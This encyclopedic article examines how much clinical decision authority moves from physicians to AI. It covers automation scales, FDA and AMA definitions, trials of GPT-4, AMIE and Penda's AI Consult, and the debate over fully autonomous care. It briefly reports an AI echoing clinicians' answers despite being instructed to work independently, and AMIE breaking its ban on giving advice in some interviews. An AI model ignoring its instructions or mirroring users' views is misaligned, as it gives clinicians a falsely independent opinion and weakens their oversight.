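# From Augmented to Autonomous AI in Clinical Decisions: How Far Authority Can Move from Physicians to Algorithms

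## What augmented, autonomous and upstream mean in medicine

Artificial intelligence (AI) in medicine is software that does work trained people would otherwise do, such as reading scans, estimating risks, proposing diagnoses and choosing drugs or doses. The first programs, in the middle of the twentieth century, followed rules written by hand. Later ones learned from images and patient records, and since about 2023 physicians and patients have also used large language models, which learn from text and answer in ordinary language. Systems built on the same technology can differ widely in how much they decide. One program shows a physician a risk score, and the physician decides what to do. Another determines from a photograph of the retina whether a patient with diabetes needs a specialist, without a physician reading the photograph.

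A simple way to tell such systems apart is to ask what happens to the patient if nobody responds to the output. The output is advice if it has no effect until a person adopts it. It is an action if it takes effect unless a person stops it, or takes effect too fast for anyone to stop. Both definitions concern decision authority, meaning the power to decide a patient's care together with responsibility for the result. Physicians' organisations, regulators and researchers draw the line between software that helps and software that decides in different places.

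### Augmented intelligence

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organisation of physicians in the United States, uses the term "augmented intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". It does so because it views these tools as supporting human decision-making and not "explicitly replac[ing]" it, according to *Future of Health*, a guide for physicians that it wrote with the consultancy Manatt Health. The American College of Physicians (ACP), which represents specialists in internal medicine, similarly stated in a 2024 policy paper that AI should complement, and not replace, the reasoning and decisions of physicians and other clinicians.

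Both statements describe a role that the profession wants AI to have, but neither gives hospitals a test they could apply to a product. The word "explicitly" leaves room for a physician to approve every suggestion unread, which in practice gives up the decision while formally keeping it. The AMA guide also lists "suggestion" among the things AI can do, and notes that in some systems a suggestion may lead automatically to an action. Its example is a tool that monitors a patient's blood glucose, alerts the patient and the clinician when the level goes out of range, and recommends an insulin dose. If an engineer connects that tool to an insulin pump, the same calculation determines the dose the patient receives.

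### The four stages of a decision

Like "augmented", "autonomous" is a vague description of a whole system, because a machine may take over some parts of a decision and not others. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, who studied how pilots and other operators work with machines, distinguished four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and carrying out the choice.

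Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. An analyser in a hospital laboratory gathers information and does much of the analysis, while a physician still chooses the treatment. A pharmacy robot that fills prescriptions automates only the last stage. An insulin pump that reads a glucose sensor and adjusts the dose automates all four stages.

The three authors rated the degree of automation on a ten-step scale. At the bottom, the person does everything. At the next three steps, the computer offers a full list of options, then a short list, then a single suggestion. At the fifth, it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at the sixth, it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. Above that, it acts first and informs the person afterwards, if at all.

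Moving from approval to veto is one step out of ten, but it reverses what happens when a physician doesn't respond. The patient's care stays as it was if the physician never opens a request for approval, whereas the machine proceeds if the physician never opens a notice with a veto. The paper also ranks the criteria for choosing how much to automate. The effects on the machine's users (workload, situational awareness, complacency and loss of skills) come first, followed by the machine's reliability and the consequences of its errors.

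### Scales used in medicine

American physicians and hospitals bill insurers using Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), a code set maintained by the AMA. Its Appendix S classifies AI software by output and governs how physicians describe AI on a bill. CPT had only one AI code when its editorial panel first considered the scheme in 2021. The panel has since accepted 43, for code years up to 2028, according to the AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*, and in May 2026 it revised the definitions because applicants and reviewers could not tell where one class ended and the next began.

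Under the revised text, AMA's *CPT Appendix S*, software is assistive when it presents clinically relevant data without calculating a new parameter or drawing a conclusion. It is augmentative when it produces a new score, index or category that contributes to the patient's management but offers no interpretation. It is autonomous when it derives such parameters and interprets them with no physician involved at the time. The earlier edition, AMA's *Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy for Medical Services and Procedures* (2025), gave an example of each class: an algorithm that assesses the risk of heart dysfunction from an electrocardiogram (assistive), an estimate of blood flow in the coronary arteries (augmentative) and retinal imaging (autonomous).

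The autonomous class has three levels:

- **Level I:** the software recommends a diagnosis or treatment, and a physician implements or rejects it.
- **Level II:** the software has an action pending, and a physician gets a "reasonable opportunity" to negate it beforehand, for instance through an alert.
- **Level III:** the software starts treatment by itself, and the treatment continues unless a physician intervenes.

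The line between advice and action therefore falls inside the autonomous class, between Level I and Level II. The AMA text applies the word "automatically" only to the algorithm's path from input to output, so a program can be autonomous for billing purposes and still do nothing until a physician agrees. Autonomous AI in the stronger sense, a system whose output settles what happens to a patient without a clinician deciding that case, begins somewhere in Level II, where an action can go ahead without the physician having seen the alert. If the physician reads the alert and lets the action go ahead, a clinician has still decided the case.

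The 2026 revision also changed the physician's role at Level III. In the AMA's 2025 edition, the software initiated treatment and a physician had to act to contest it. The new wording adds oversight and review of the software's performance, typically over several interventions, to see whether the treatment is meeting its goals. This is a form of retrospective review, in which a clinician checks all or some decisions after they have taken effect. Appendix S helps applicants word a billing code. It does not authorize the use of any product, and safety remains the responsibility of regulators.

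A five-level scale for medical AI, proposed in 2020 and modeled on the levels of driving automation, grades a system by who monitors and responds to medical events, whether a backup decision-maker is expected and available, and how narrow the system's field is. At the two lower levels, the software presents data or supports a decision, and the clinician decides and bears the liability. Level 3 is the first at which the software acts, with a clinician standing by as backup. Liability there depends on whether the software made the error or the clinician did after stepping in. Level 4 removes the backup within a limited field. Level 5 would do so in any medical setting, an arrangement the 2020 proposal describes as unlikely to be safe in the near term. The scale is useful because it accounts for backup, which can differ between systems that run identical software.

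Language models needed their own scale because they can do anything from explaining a word to operating a hospital's record system. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) sets out four levels. At L0 the model explains medical concepts without advising anyone. At L1 it extracts and summarises information from records. At L2 it gives recommendations about a particular patient but cannot use tools or change the record, so a clinician must turn its text into orders, which takes time and can introduce copying errors. At L3 it plans a task, retrieves the patient's earlier results, drafts an order and queues it for a clinician's signature.

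Ye and colleagues place their main boundary between L2 and L3, where the model starts to operate tools. Crossing it changes nothing for the patient, because an unsigned draft has no effect. All four levels are advice in the sense that nothing happens to the patient if nobody responds, and the scale includes no level beyond that. They expect later systems to carry out low-risk steps that a hospital has approved in advance, without a signature each time, but they don't assign that arrangement a level.

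Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2026) go further in *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems*. At the top level of their three-level scale, designed mainly for medical imaging, a system runs a whole workflow from image quality checks through diagnosis to follow-up appointments, and calls a person only for exceptions. They judge that no current system fully reaches this level. Billing codes for autonomous retinal imaging exist, which is consistent with that judgment because a program can answer one narrow question on its own without running the rest of the workflow.

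### The FDA's test for decision support

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, needs a line for another purpose: to determine which software it oversees at all. In the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, Congress took some decision-support software out of the legal definition of a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the guidance in force since 29 January 2026, gives the agency's reading of the law. Software escapes the definition only if it meets four conditions:

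1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern such as the readings of a continuous glucose monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or offers recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software in deciding about an individual patient.

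Software that does not meet all the conditions for exemption remains a device under the FDA's rules, but this does not make it illegal. Software that gives recommendations to patients or their carers is a device even if it meets the other conditions.

The FDA accepts software recommendations that inform or influence a professional's judgment, but not those that replace or direct it. It accepts a list of options, even a ranked one, but normally not a single specific instruction. However, the agency does not intend to enforce its device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

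The condition of independent review bears most directly on who decides. The FDA recommends that developers meet it by stating the intended users and patients, identifying the input data, and describing in plain language how the algorithm works, what data it is based on and how it performed in clinical studies. The output should also show what is missing or uncertain for the individual patient. Urgent uses do not qualify, because a professional is unlikely to have time for the review. A program that estimates a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can fall outside the agency's focus, but not if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. The FDA justifies this limit by citing automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. This bias leads people to follow bad advice and to overlook problems that the machine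 did not flag, and the agency expects it to grow when time is short.

A tool can meet the condition even if a busy clinician never opens the explanation, because the condition concerns what the software makes possible, not what physicians do with it. Researchers dispute whether physicians' review improves the result even when it takes place. The condition also does not measure accuracy. Software that reads X-rays remains within the device definition even if it is excellent, while a mediocre program can fall outside it if its explanations are clear.

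In August 2026 the agency began to consider a graded approach for generative AI, which produces new text or images. FDA (2026) asked for public comment on a discussion paper that is neither guidance nor a proposed rule. The approach would rank each function on two axes. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes the first as running from non-directive information through action-directing information and supervised action to fully autonomous action. The second is the harm a wrong output could do.

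This scheme draws a line between advice that informs people and advice that tells them what to do. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) objected that the line is "not self-evident" and asked for worked examples, but agreed that adding "talk to your doctor" does not make an output less directive. The Chamber represents manufacturers, among others, and manufacturers want predictable rules, but its objection is sound. The sentence "your symptoms fit strep throat, which antibiotics cure" gives no instruction but leaves little doubt about what to do next.

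### One sore throat, four arrangements

An adult messages a clinic through its website to report a sore throat, fever, swollen glands in the neck and no cough. Most sore throats are viral and pass without treatment. This pattern of symptoms raises the chance of an infection with streptococcal bacteria, which a throat swab can detect and penicillin can treat. A model processes the message and classifies the patient as needing a swab. The model and this classification stay the same in everything that follows.

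Suppose the AI gathers and analyses the information but only suggests the test, and a physician chooses and orders it. This is almost the same as one of the FDA's examples of software that is not a device, which ranks diagnostic tests based on a patient's symptoms and lets the physician review the basis for the ranking. If the software also analyses a photograph of the patient's throat, it becomes a device, even though the physician's authority is unchanged.

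In prior review, the AI drafts the order and queues it for signature, and a clinician checks each decision before it takes effect. The physician has as much authority as before, but agreeing with one click is now easier than thinking through a reason to disagree, so automation bias is more likely.

In another clinic, the software's order goes to the nurse after thirty minutes unless the physician cancels it. The software can now act without the physician's approval, so a physician's inattention lets the test go ahead instead of delaying it.

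Finally, the AI may act alone, ordering the swab, receiving the result and sending a penicillin prescription to the pharmacy. A physician reviews a sample of cases at the end of the week. The clinic can also have the system pass a case to a clinician when it is uncertain or when a safety rule applies, for example if the patient reports trouble breathing or a penicillin allergy. Whoever writes these escalation rules then decides which cases the system passes on.

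| Arrangement | If nobody responds | Last chance to intervene | AMA level | Ye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI suggests a swab | No swab | Before ordering | Autonomous, Level I | L2 |
| AI drafts the order | No swab | Before signing | Autonomous, Level I | L3 |
| AI orders unless stopped | Swab goes ahead | Within thirty minutes | Autonomous, Level II | Beyond the scale |
| AI orders and treats alone | Swab and penicillin go ahead | After treatment starts, if at all | Autonomous, Level III | Beyond the scale |

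The automatic order also shows what "upstream" means. A decision moves upstream when an algorithm makes it before a clinician sees the case, even if people still make every later decision. Suppose the patient has a swab the evening before a morning appointment. The physician opens the record, finds a positive result and has full authority over the antibiotic, but the algorithm has already decided whether to test. Some upstream decisions matter more. If the software told patients with a cough that they needed no appointment, the physician would never meet them and might never learn which of them had needed one.

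A model that is wrong about five patients in a hundred has the same error rate in all four arrangements, even as authority passes from the physician to the software. A better model, wrong about one in a hundred, would still only make suggestions if the clinic let it do no more. In *Grounding Clinical AI Competency in Human Cognition Through the Clinical World Model*, Safavi-Naini, Meftah and colleagues (2026) list the authority assigned to an AI system as one dimension of its competency, alongside the disease, the task and the care setting. They argue that good performance at one combination of these is minimal evidence about another, but they derive this from the structure of their framework and do not measure it. The argument is still persuasive for the sore throat, because a trial of suggestions measures what the software and the physician achieve together, while a clinic that lets the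 software prescribe alone needs to know how often it errs when nobody checks its decisions, and whether it escalates the right patients.

The chance to intervene varies independently of both. A clinic can leave the final decision to its physicians but send the alert while they are in surgery, or it can let the software place routine orders and allow hours to cancel them. How much time is enough depends on the action. If a physician cancels the swab before the nurse begins, that completely undoes the software's decision. Canceling the penicillin on the second day stops the course but cannot reverse an allergic reaction to the first tablet. The AMA wording for Level II requires a reasonable opportunity to negate an action but doesn't specify how long that is.

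## Language models that advise physicians

When a language model suggests a throat swab and a physician decides whether to order it, the physician keeps decision authority. The usual argument for this arrangement is that the pair should do better than either one alone, because the model recalls more medicine and the physician catches its mistakes. This assumes both that physicians do better with AI than without it, which would be a reason to buy the software, and that AI does better with a physician than without one, which would be a reason to keep the physician in charge. Trials since 2023 support the first claim much more strongly than the second.

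### Trials with written cases

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the early trials, which in late 2023 randomly assigned 50 American physicians to use their usual reference sources with or without OpenAI's GPT-4. Each physician had an hour for up to six written cases based on real patients. Graders who did not know which group had produced an answer scored the candidate diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

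The researchers obtained that 92% with a prompt they had refined beforehand, whereas the physicians had to write their own questions and didn't see the answers behind that score. Of the 25 physicians with access to GPT-4, 16 had previously used it less than once a month or never. The trial therefore shows that physicians can fail to get correct answers that a chatbot is able to give, but it doesn't show how often they overrule a correct answer once they see it.

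Two years later, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested whether a better-designed exchange between clinician and AI would close the gap. They used the same cases and scoring with 70 American clinicians. They instructed their version of GPT-4 to analyse the case independently, list where it and the clinician agreed or disagreed, and comment on each diagnosis. Twenty-seven clinicians saw the AI's opinion before giving their own. The other 43 answered first, pasted their answers into the system and could then revise them.

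The 43 clinicians averaged 75% before consulting the AI and 82% afterwards. Those who saw the AI's opinion first averaged 85%. The AI alone averaged 87% (the paper's abstract gives 90%), not significantly different from either group. The second opinion raised the score for the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that matter most to a patient, in 52 cases and lowered it in 12.

The AI's opinion was less independent when it came second. In a sample of transcripts, the AI's list contained all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 3% of cases when the AI answered first, but in 48% when it had already received the clinician's answer. The AI was instructed to disregard that answer but did not reliably do so. A clinic that wants an independent second opinion should therefore have the AI answer before it receives the clinician's view, even if the clinician reads the result later.

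Two further trials compared all three conditions, according to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in *Nature Medicine*. One gave 92 physicians GPT-4 for planning treatment. The other gave 20 internists a Google model for diagnosing 302 difficult published cases and measured whether the ten diagnoses they listed included the correct one.

| Task | Physicians alone | Physicians with AI | AI alone |
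|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with an ordinary chatbot | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Diagnosis with a structured exchange | 75% | 82% (AI second), 85% (AI first) | 87% |
| Treatment planning | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Difficult published cases | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |

In every row, physicians with AI scored higher than physicians alone but no higher than the AI alone. The gap between physicians with AI and the AI alone ranges from less than one point to 16 points, so it depends heavily on the task and on how the software presents its advice.

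The same pattern appears outside medicine. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two working alone. Combining them tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task and to hurt when the AI was better. According to MIT Sloan's summary, *Humans and AI* (2024), combinations did worse at making decisions but showed promise in creative work. Diagnosis is a decision, so the average is discouraging for medicine. However, the studies were published between January 2020 and June 2023, and ChatGPT appeared only in the last months of that period, so most of the experiments tested older kinds of software.

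### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

A physician can err by accepting wrong advice or by rejecting correct advice. Qazi and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, measured the harm from accepting wrong advice. In the summer of 2025, they gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases, with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

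Physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9%, and those with the flawed set scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Three of the six recommendations were sound in both groups, so the loss on the flawed cases was probably about 28 points, if performance on the others was unaffected. No group worked without AI, so the trial cannot show whether the flawed set was worse than no advice. An error rate of one half is far higher than a clinic would tolerate. Rarer errors would do less harm in total, but physicians would also have less reason to stay alert.

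Training helps physicians use good advice. *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), a notice of a research talk from the Saudi university KAUST, reports that a course in AI literacy improved diagnostic accuracy by 27.5 points in an earlier trial. The result from Pakistan shows that such training does not remove automation bias. Long experience does not remove it either. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of very experienced readers fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and that of inexperienced readers from 79.7% to 19.8%.

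There is less evidence from real consultations, and it is less alarming. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of a chatbot that prepared patients' cases before they saw a specialist. The researchers compared the physicians' notes and found no significant difference between the groups in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. They took this as evidence that physicians were not simply adopting what the chatbot wrote. But the result is equally consistent with physicians ignoring the chatbot, and the comparison does not isolate cases in which the chatbot was wrong.

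Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, is the tendency to reject a machine's output even when it is more accurate than one's own judgment. It appears in roughly three-quarters of studies on the subject and is strongest among highly trained experts, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). The two tendencies make it hard to train reviewers. Warning physicians that the software makes mistakes may reduce automation bias, but it also gives them a reason to override correct advice. Physicians need a way to tell which outputs to doubt, which a general increase or decrease in trust does not provide.

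### When review helps

Review improves accuracy if the reviewer corrects more errors than they introduce. Suppose an AI is right in a share *a* of cases. A reviewer corrects a share *c* of its errors and wrongly changes a share *w* of its correct outputs. The accuracy after review is

*a* + (1 − *a*)*c* − *aw*

and review helps only when (1 − *a*)*c* is greater than *aw*.

A reviewer who corrects half of an AI's errors but wrongly changes 10% of its right answers would make a 92% accurate AI less accurate. In every 100 outputs, the reviewer would correct 4 of the 8 wrong ones but spoil 9.2 of the 92 right ones, so accuracy would fall by 5.2 points. With a 70% accurate AI, the same reviewer would correct 15 outputs and spoil 7, raising accuracy by 8 points.

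| AI accuracy | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 15 points | 7 points | 78% |
| 80% | 10 points | 8 points | 82% |
| 92% | 4 points | 9.2 points | 86.8% |
| 99% | 0.5 points | 9.9 points | 89.6% |

Review by this physician neither raises nor lowers accuracy when the AI is about 83% accurate. Above that level, review lowers it, even though the physician is no less skilled. The last column still rises from top to bottom, so patients whose physicians review a better AI do better than patients whose physicians review a worse one. But they also fall further short of what the AI could have achieved alone.

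The condition also helps to reconcile findings that seem to conflict. Lam and colleagues, in *The Lancet Digital Health*, found that physician input improved AI answers, whereas the physicians in the GPT-4 trial scored far below the model. These results can both be right because the value of review depends on how often the AI errs and on whether the physician recognises its errors without changing its correct answers. When Everett and colleagues instead had an AI comment on clinicians' answers, improvements outnumbered setbacks by 52 to 12, so the AI easily met the condition as a reviewer.

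Human review would be more useful than in the example if physicians changed fewer right answers. When the model is 92% accurate and physicians correct half its errors, review raises accuracy as long as they spoil no more than about 4% of the right answers. Errors also differ in the harm they do, and a missed heart attack can easily outweigh several unnecessary blood tests. If the mistakes that physicians catch are on average at least 2.3 times as harmful as those they introduce, the review in the example reduces total harm even though it lowers accuracy.

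Escalation makes the largest difference. Suppose the AI with 92% accuracy sends the same reviewer only the 10 cases in 100 about which it is least certain, and half of its answers to those are wrong. The reviewer then corrects 2.5 errors and changes 0.5 right answers to wrong ones, which raises accuracy to 94%. This works only if the system's uncertainty identifies the cases it is likely to get wrong, because the physician never sees the errors it makes confidently.

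### AMIE: the AI interviews and the physician approves

Google has tested something close to prior review with the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE), which uses Google's language models to interview patients by text. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that may ask questions but may not give the patient a diagnosis or a recommendation. A second program checks each message for medical advice before the patient sees it. After the interview, the system writes a clinical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A physician later reads and edits these, then either approves the message or arranges a follow-up consultation, and the patient gets no advice until the physician acts.

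The researchers tested this on 60 scenarios with actors as patients. Nurse practitioners, physician assistants and early-career physicians did the same job under the same restrictions. Supervising physicians then reviewed all the notes without knowing whether AMIE or a clinician had written them. Raters found that AMIE kept to the ban on medical advice in 90% of the interviews. Its leading diagnosis was right in 81.7% of scenarios, compared with 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 53.3% for the early-career physicians. Physicians spent about 40% less time reviewing an AMIE case than physicians in an earlier study had spent on a full text consultation.

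The supervisors' edits are the most direct evidence on whether physicians' review improves a model's output. The edits improved the quality of AMIE's diagnoses in 4 of the 60 scenarios and reduced it in 13, so on these ratings the review did not meet the condition for being useful. The same supervisors improved 10 of the 60 diagnoses from the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 12 of the 60 from the early-career physicians, which is consistent with weaker drafts leaving a reviewer more to correct.

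Some edits that lowered a rating would not have harmed a patient. Supervisors often shortened AMIE's notes, for instance by removing the justification for its list of diagnoses, and raters may have marked the shorter version down. The edits also had less effect on treatment plans than on diagnoses. The supervisors worked only from text, whereas a physician who examines the patient may notice a rash or a limp that nobody mentioned in the chat. Vedadi and colleagues think their results probably underestimate what clinicians can do, because the set-up was unfamiliar.

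In 2025 a different version of AMIE interviewed real patients at a primary care practice in Boston (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*). One hundred adults with urgent but not emergency complaints chatted with it up to five days before an appointment. This version did tell patients about possible diagnoses, presenting them as topics to discuss with their clinician. A physician watched every conversation live and could stop it if the patient was in danger or distress, but never had to. The supervisor did interject in three cases, once because AMIE had described a past operation as upcoming.

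Reviewers established the final diagnosis from each patient's record eight weeks later. AMIE's list had included it in 88 of the 98 cases with complete data, and its first choice was right in 55. Physicians who did not know the source of the diagnoses rated AMIE's and those of the clinic's clinicians about equally. They found no significant difference in the safety of the treatment plans but rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and more cost-effective. Clinicians seem to benefit from knowing what their clinic can arrange and what a patient will actually do, which written cases rarely test.

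The clinicians received AMIE's conversation and its list of possible diagnoses before the appointment, so the study did not compare AI with unaided clinicians, although 16 of the 60 who returned a survey said they had not had a chance to read the material. In about half the cases, the final diagnosis rested on clinical judgment with no confirming test, so AMIE's list may have influenced the standard against which the researchers measured it. Nobody saw AMIE's treatment plans during the visit. The study therefore supports the safety of the interview under live supervision, but does not show what happens when a physician has to approve an AI's plan for a real patient.

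### AI Consult: the clinician decides and the AI checks

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has a tool called AI Consult that runs in the background of the electronic record and uses GPT-4o to check what the clinician enters. A green mark means no concern, and a yellow mark offers a comment that the clinician may open. A red alert appears as a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing but can then disregard. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers rather than physicians. Clinical officers in Kenya complete a three-year diploma and deliver much of the country's primary care.

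In an earlier version, clinicians had to click a button to request feedback, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) also reports that when the alert arrived as the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, the clinician had often already explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Penda therefore moved the check to the moment the clinician finishes each part of the record.

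Korom and colleagues, some of whom work for Penda or OpenAI, compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Independent physicians who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. Over the study, the share of those clinicians' visits that initially triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35%, which suggests they learned from the alerts. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of their patients and 4.3% of the other clinicians' patients said they were not feeling better, a difference that chance could explain.

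A randomised trial then tested whether fewer documented errors meant healthier patients. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned higher-level care, or suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis.

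Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the comparison group. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimate favoured AI (odds ratio 0.77), but the range of plausible values (0.55 to 1.08) included no effect. The result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. They found no sign that the tool had caused serious harm, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

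The records again looked better when clinicians had AI Consult, as reviewers were more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate. Michigan Public (2026) reported that a clinician, Njeri, credited the tool with helping to catch a child's heart defect. Njeri said that on any other day the child "would have just gone home". Such benefits may be real but too rare, or too slow to appear, to change a two-week failure rate among patients who mostly have infections that clear up on their own.

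Clinicians also left much of the advice unused. An expert panel examined 1,000 red alerts and judged about 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the clinician's response justified in only 28.4%. Possible explanations include algorithm aversion, lack of time, patients who could not pay for a test, and alerts that recommended more than the visit required. A trial in which clinicians often set the advice aside measures how the tool performs in ordinary use, which a clinic buying it needs to know, but not how patients would fare if someone carried out the advice.

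The benefit might also be larger where care starts out worse, since Penda already audits its clinicians and gives them regular feedback. It might be smaller in hospitals in richer countries, and the researchers want a separate evaluation there, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

### The argument that AI alone will be better

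In August 2026, the medical journal *JAMA* published an essay by Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla that rejects the premise of augmented intelligence. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* argues that AI alone is likely to provide better care in the cognitive work of medicine than physicians do, whether or not they use AI. Emanuel, a physician and bioethicist who once advised the White House on health policy, is at the University of Pennsylvania, where Baker-Butler is a research fellow.

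They argue that language models already match or outperform physicians at five tasks: taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment according to guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They expect the gap to widen because models are improving while physicians may lose skills by relying on them. They also argue that where AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is better than the two together, so a physician who stays involved to correct the AI's errors will tend to make care worse. The essay ends by forecasting that autonomous AI will probably be ready for some clinical workflows, "maybe many", by 2030.

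The evidence includes the 92% and 76% figures from the GPT-4 trial and the pooled experiments of Vaccaro and colleagues. The essay also relies on large differences in simulations, which Medical Economics and epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) summarise. In 159 simulated consultations, AMIE prescribed appropriate treatment in 90% of cases and primary care physicians did so in 37%. OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while internists did so in 15.9% of a subset of them. A Microsoft system solved difficult cases about four times as often as physicians, at lower cost, but the physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. A trial of a voice assistant that adjusted insulin doses provides one of the few results from actual patients.

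Nearly all the other data come from written cases and actors, where someone has already selected the relevant facts or put them in a script. Real patients forget symptoms, answer a different question or come about something other than what they told the receptionist. The essay acknowledges this weakness, and it exempts radiology from its conclusion because AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians there. It sets aside a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of them tested older versions of ChatGPT. The objection is fair, but as epocrates points out, newer models have also replaced several of those on which the essay relies. Since newer models are usually stronger, an older model's successes are better evidence of what current models can do than its failures are of what they cannot.

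Two of the four authors stand to gain if readers accept the conclusion. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, which uses AI to provide primary care online, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. These interests are a reason to check how the authors chose their studies, but they don't affect the results of the trials, which other researchers conducted.

### Replies from physicians

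John Whyte, chief executive of the AMA, answered that medicine is more than the tasks on the essay's list. He told Axios in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that running a diagnostic test is not by itself practising medicine, and that AI tools augment a practice that is "an art". He also doubted that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room.

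This reply leaves room for software to diagnose without a physician checking every case. If a physician's special contribution is human connection and weighing a patient's goals, a clinic could leave the diagnosis to software and the conversation about treatment to a person. The chest-pain example is a stronger argument about urgent, physical care than about sore throats. Most of the profession agrees with Whyte, however. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports that in a survey by Sermo, a network for physicians, 99% said physicians should retain final authority over AI-assisted recommendations, and none wanted AI to manage routine decisions without oversight. The survey measured acceptance, not which arrangement is safer.

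Robert Wachter, whom Emanuel and colleagues name as the person they disagree with, had set out the opposite ranking before their essay appeared. In *A Giant Leap*, as they describe it, he predicts that physicians aided by AI will provide the highest tier of care and that AI alone will be medicine's "economy class". The prediction assumes that physicians with AI will outperform AI alone, which none of the four comparisons in written cases found. It could still come true for patients whose problems depend on an examination, a procedure or a long acquaintance. Wachter and Emanuel nevertheless both expect software to practise some medicine on its own, and both want rules for it. With Alon Bergman, they had earlier proposed in *JAMA* that regulators license autonomous systems somewhat as they license physicians, as Axios reported.

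Other critics challenged the evidence. The cardiologist Eric Topol objected that the studies were not based on real-world medicine and that the claim "remains unproven", as Southwick (2026) reports in *Ezekiel Emanuel*. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji said decades of efforts to improve hospital care show that doing better on a measurable step, such as following a guideline, often fails to make patients healthier. He cited the Penda trial, in which the records improved but the rate of treatment failure did not. This is a strong objection to inferring better care from better answers. It applies equally to the claim that physicians with AI provide the best care, because the Penda trial tested that combination.

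### Which steps hold

Models outperform physicians at reasoning from information that has already been collected. Several research groups have found this with different models, including in tests on real records. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* reports that in a study of 76 emergency cases, OpenAI's o1 model gave the exact or a very close diagnosis at triage in 67.1% of cases, compared with 55.3% for physicians. Research has not established that models also outperform physicians with live patients. In Boston, AMIE's diagnoses were about as good as those of clinicians who had access to its output, but its plans were less practical.

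In experiments, a physician's involvement lowers the performance of a better AI on average, but not always. The essay's best-known example, the fall from 92% to 76%, supports this claim less than it appears to, because those physicians were questioning a chatbot rather than reviewing its conclusions. The edits to AMIE's diagnoses support it much better. However, the structured exchange of Everett and colleagues brought clinicians to within a few points of the AI, and in treatment planning the two were level. Better design can evidently recover most of the loss, but none of these designs has yet produced a clear gain over the AI alone.

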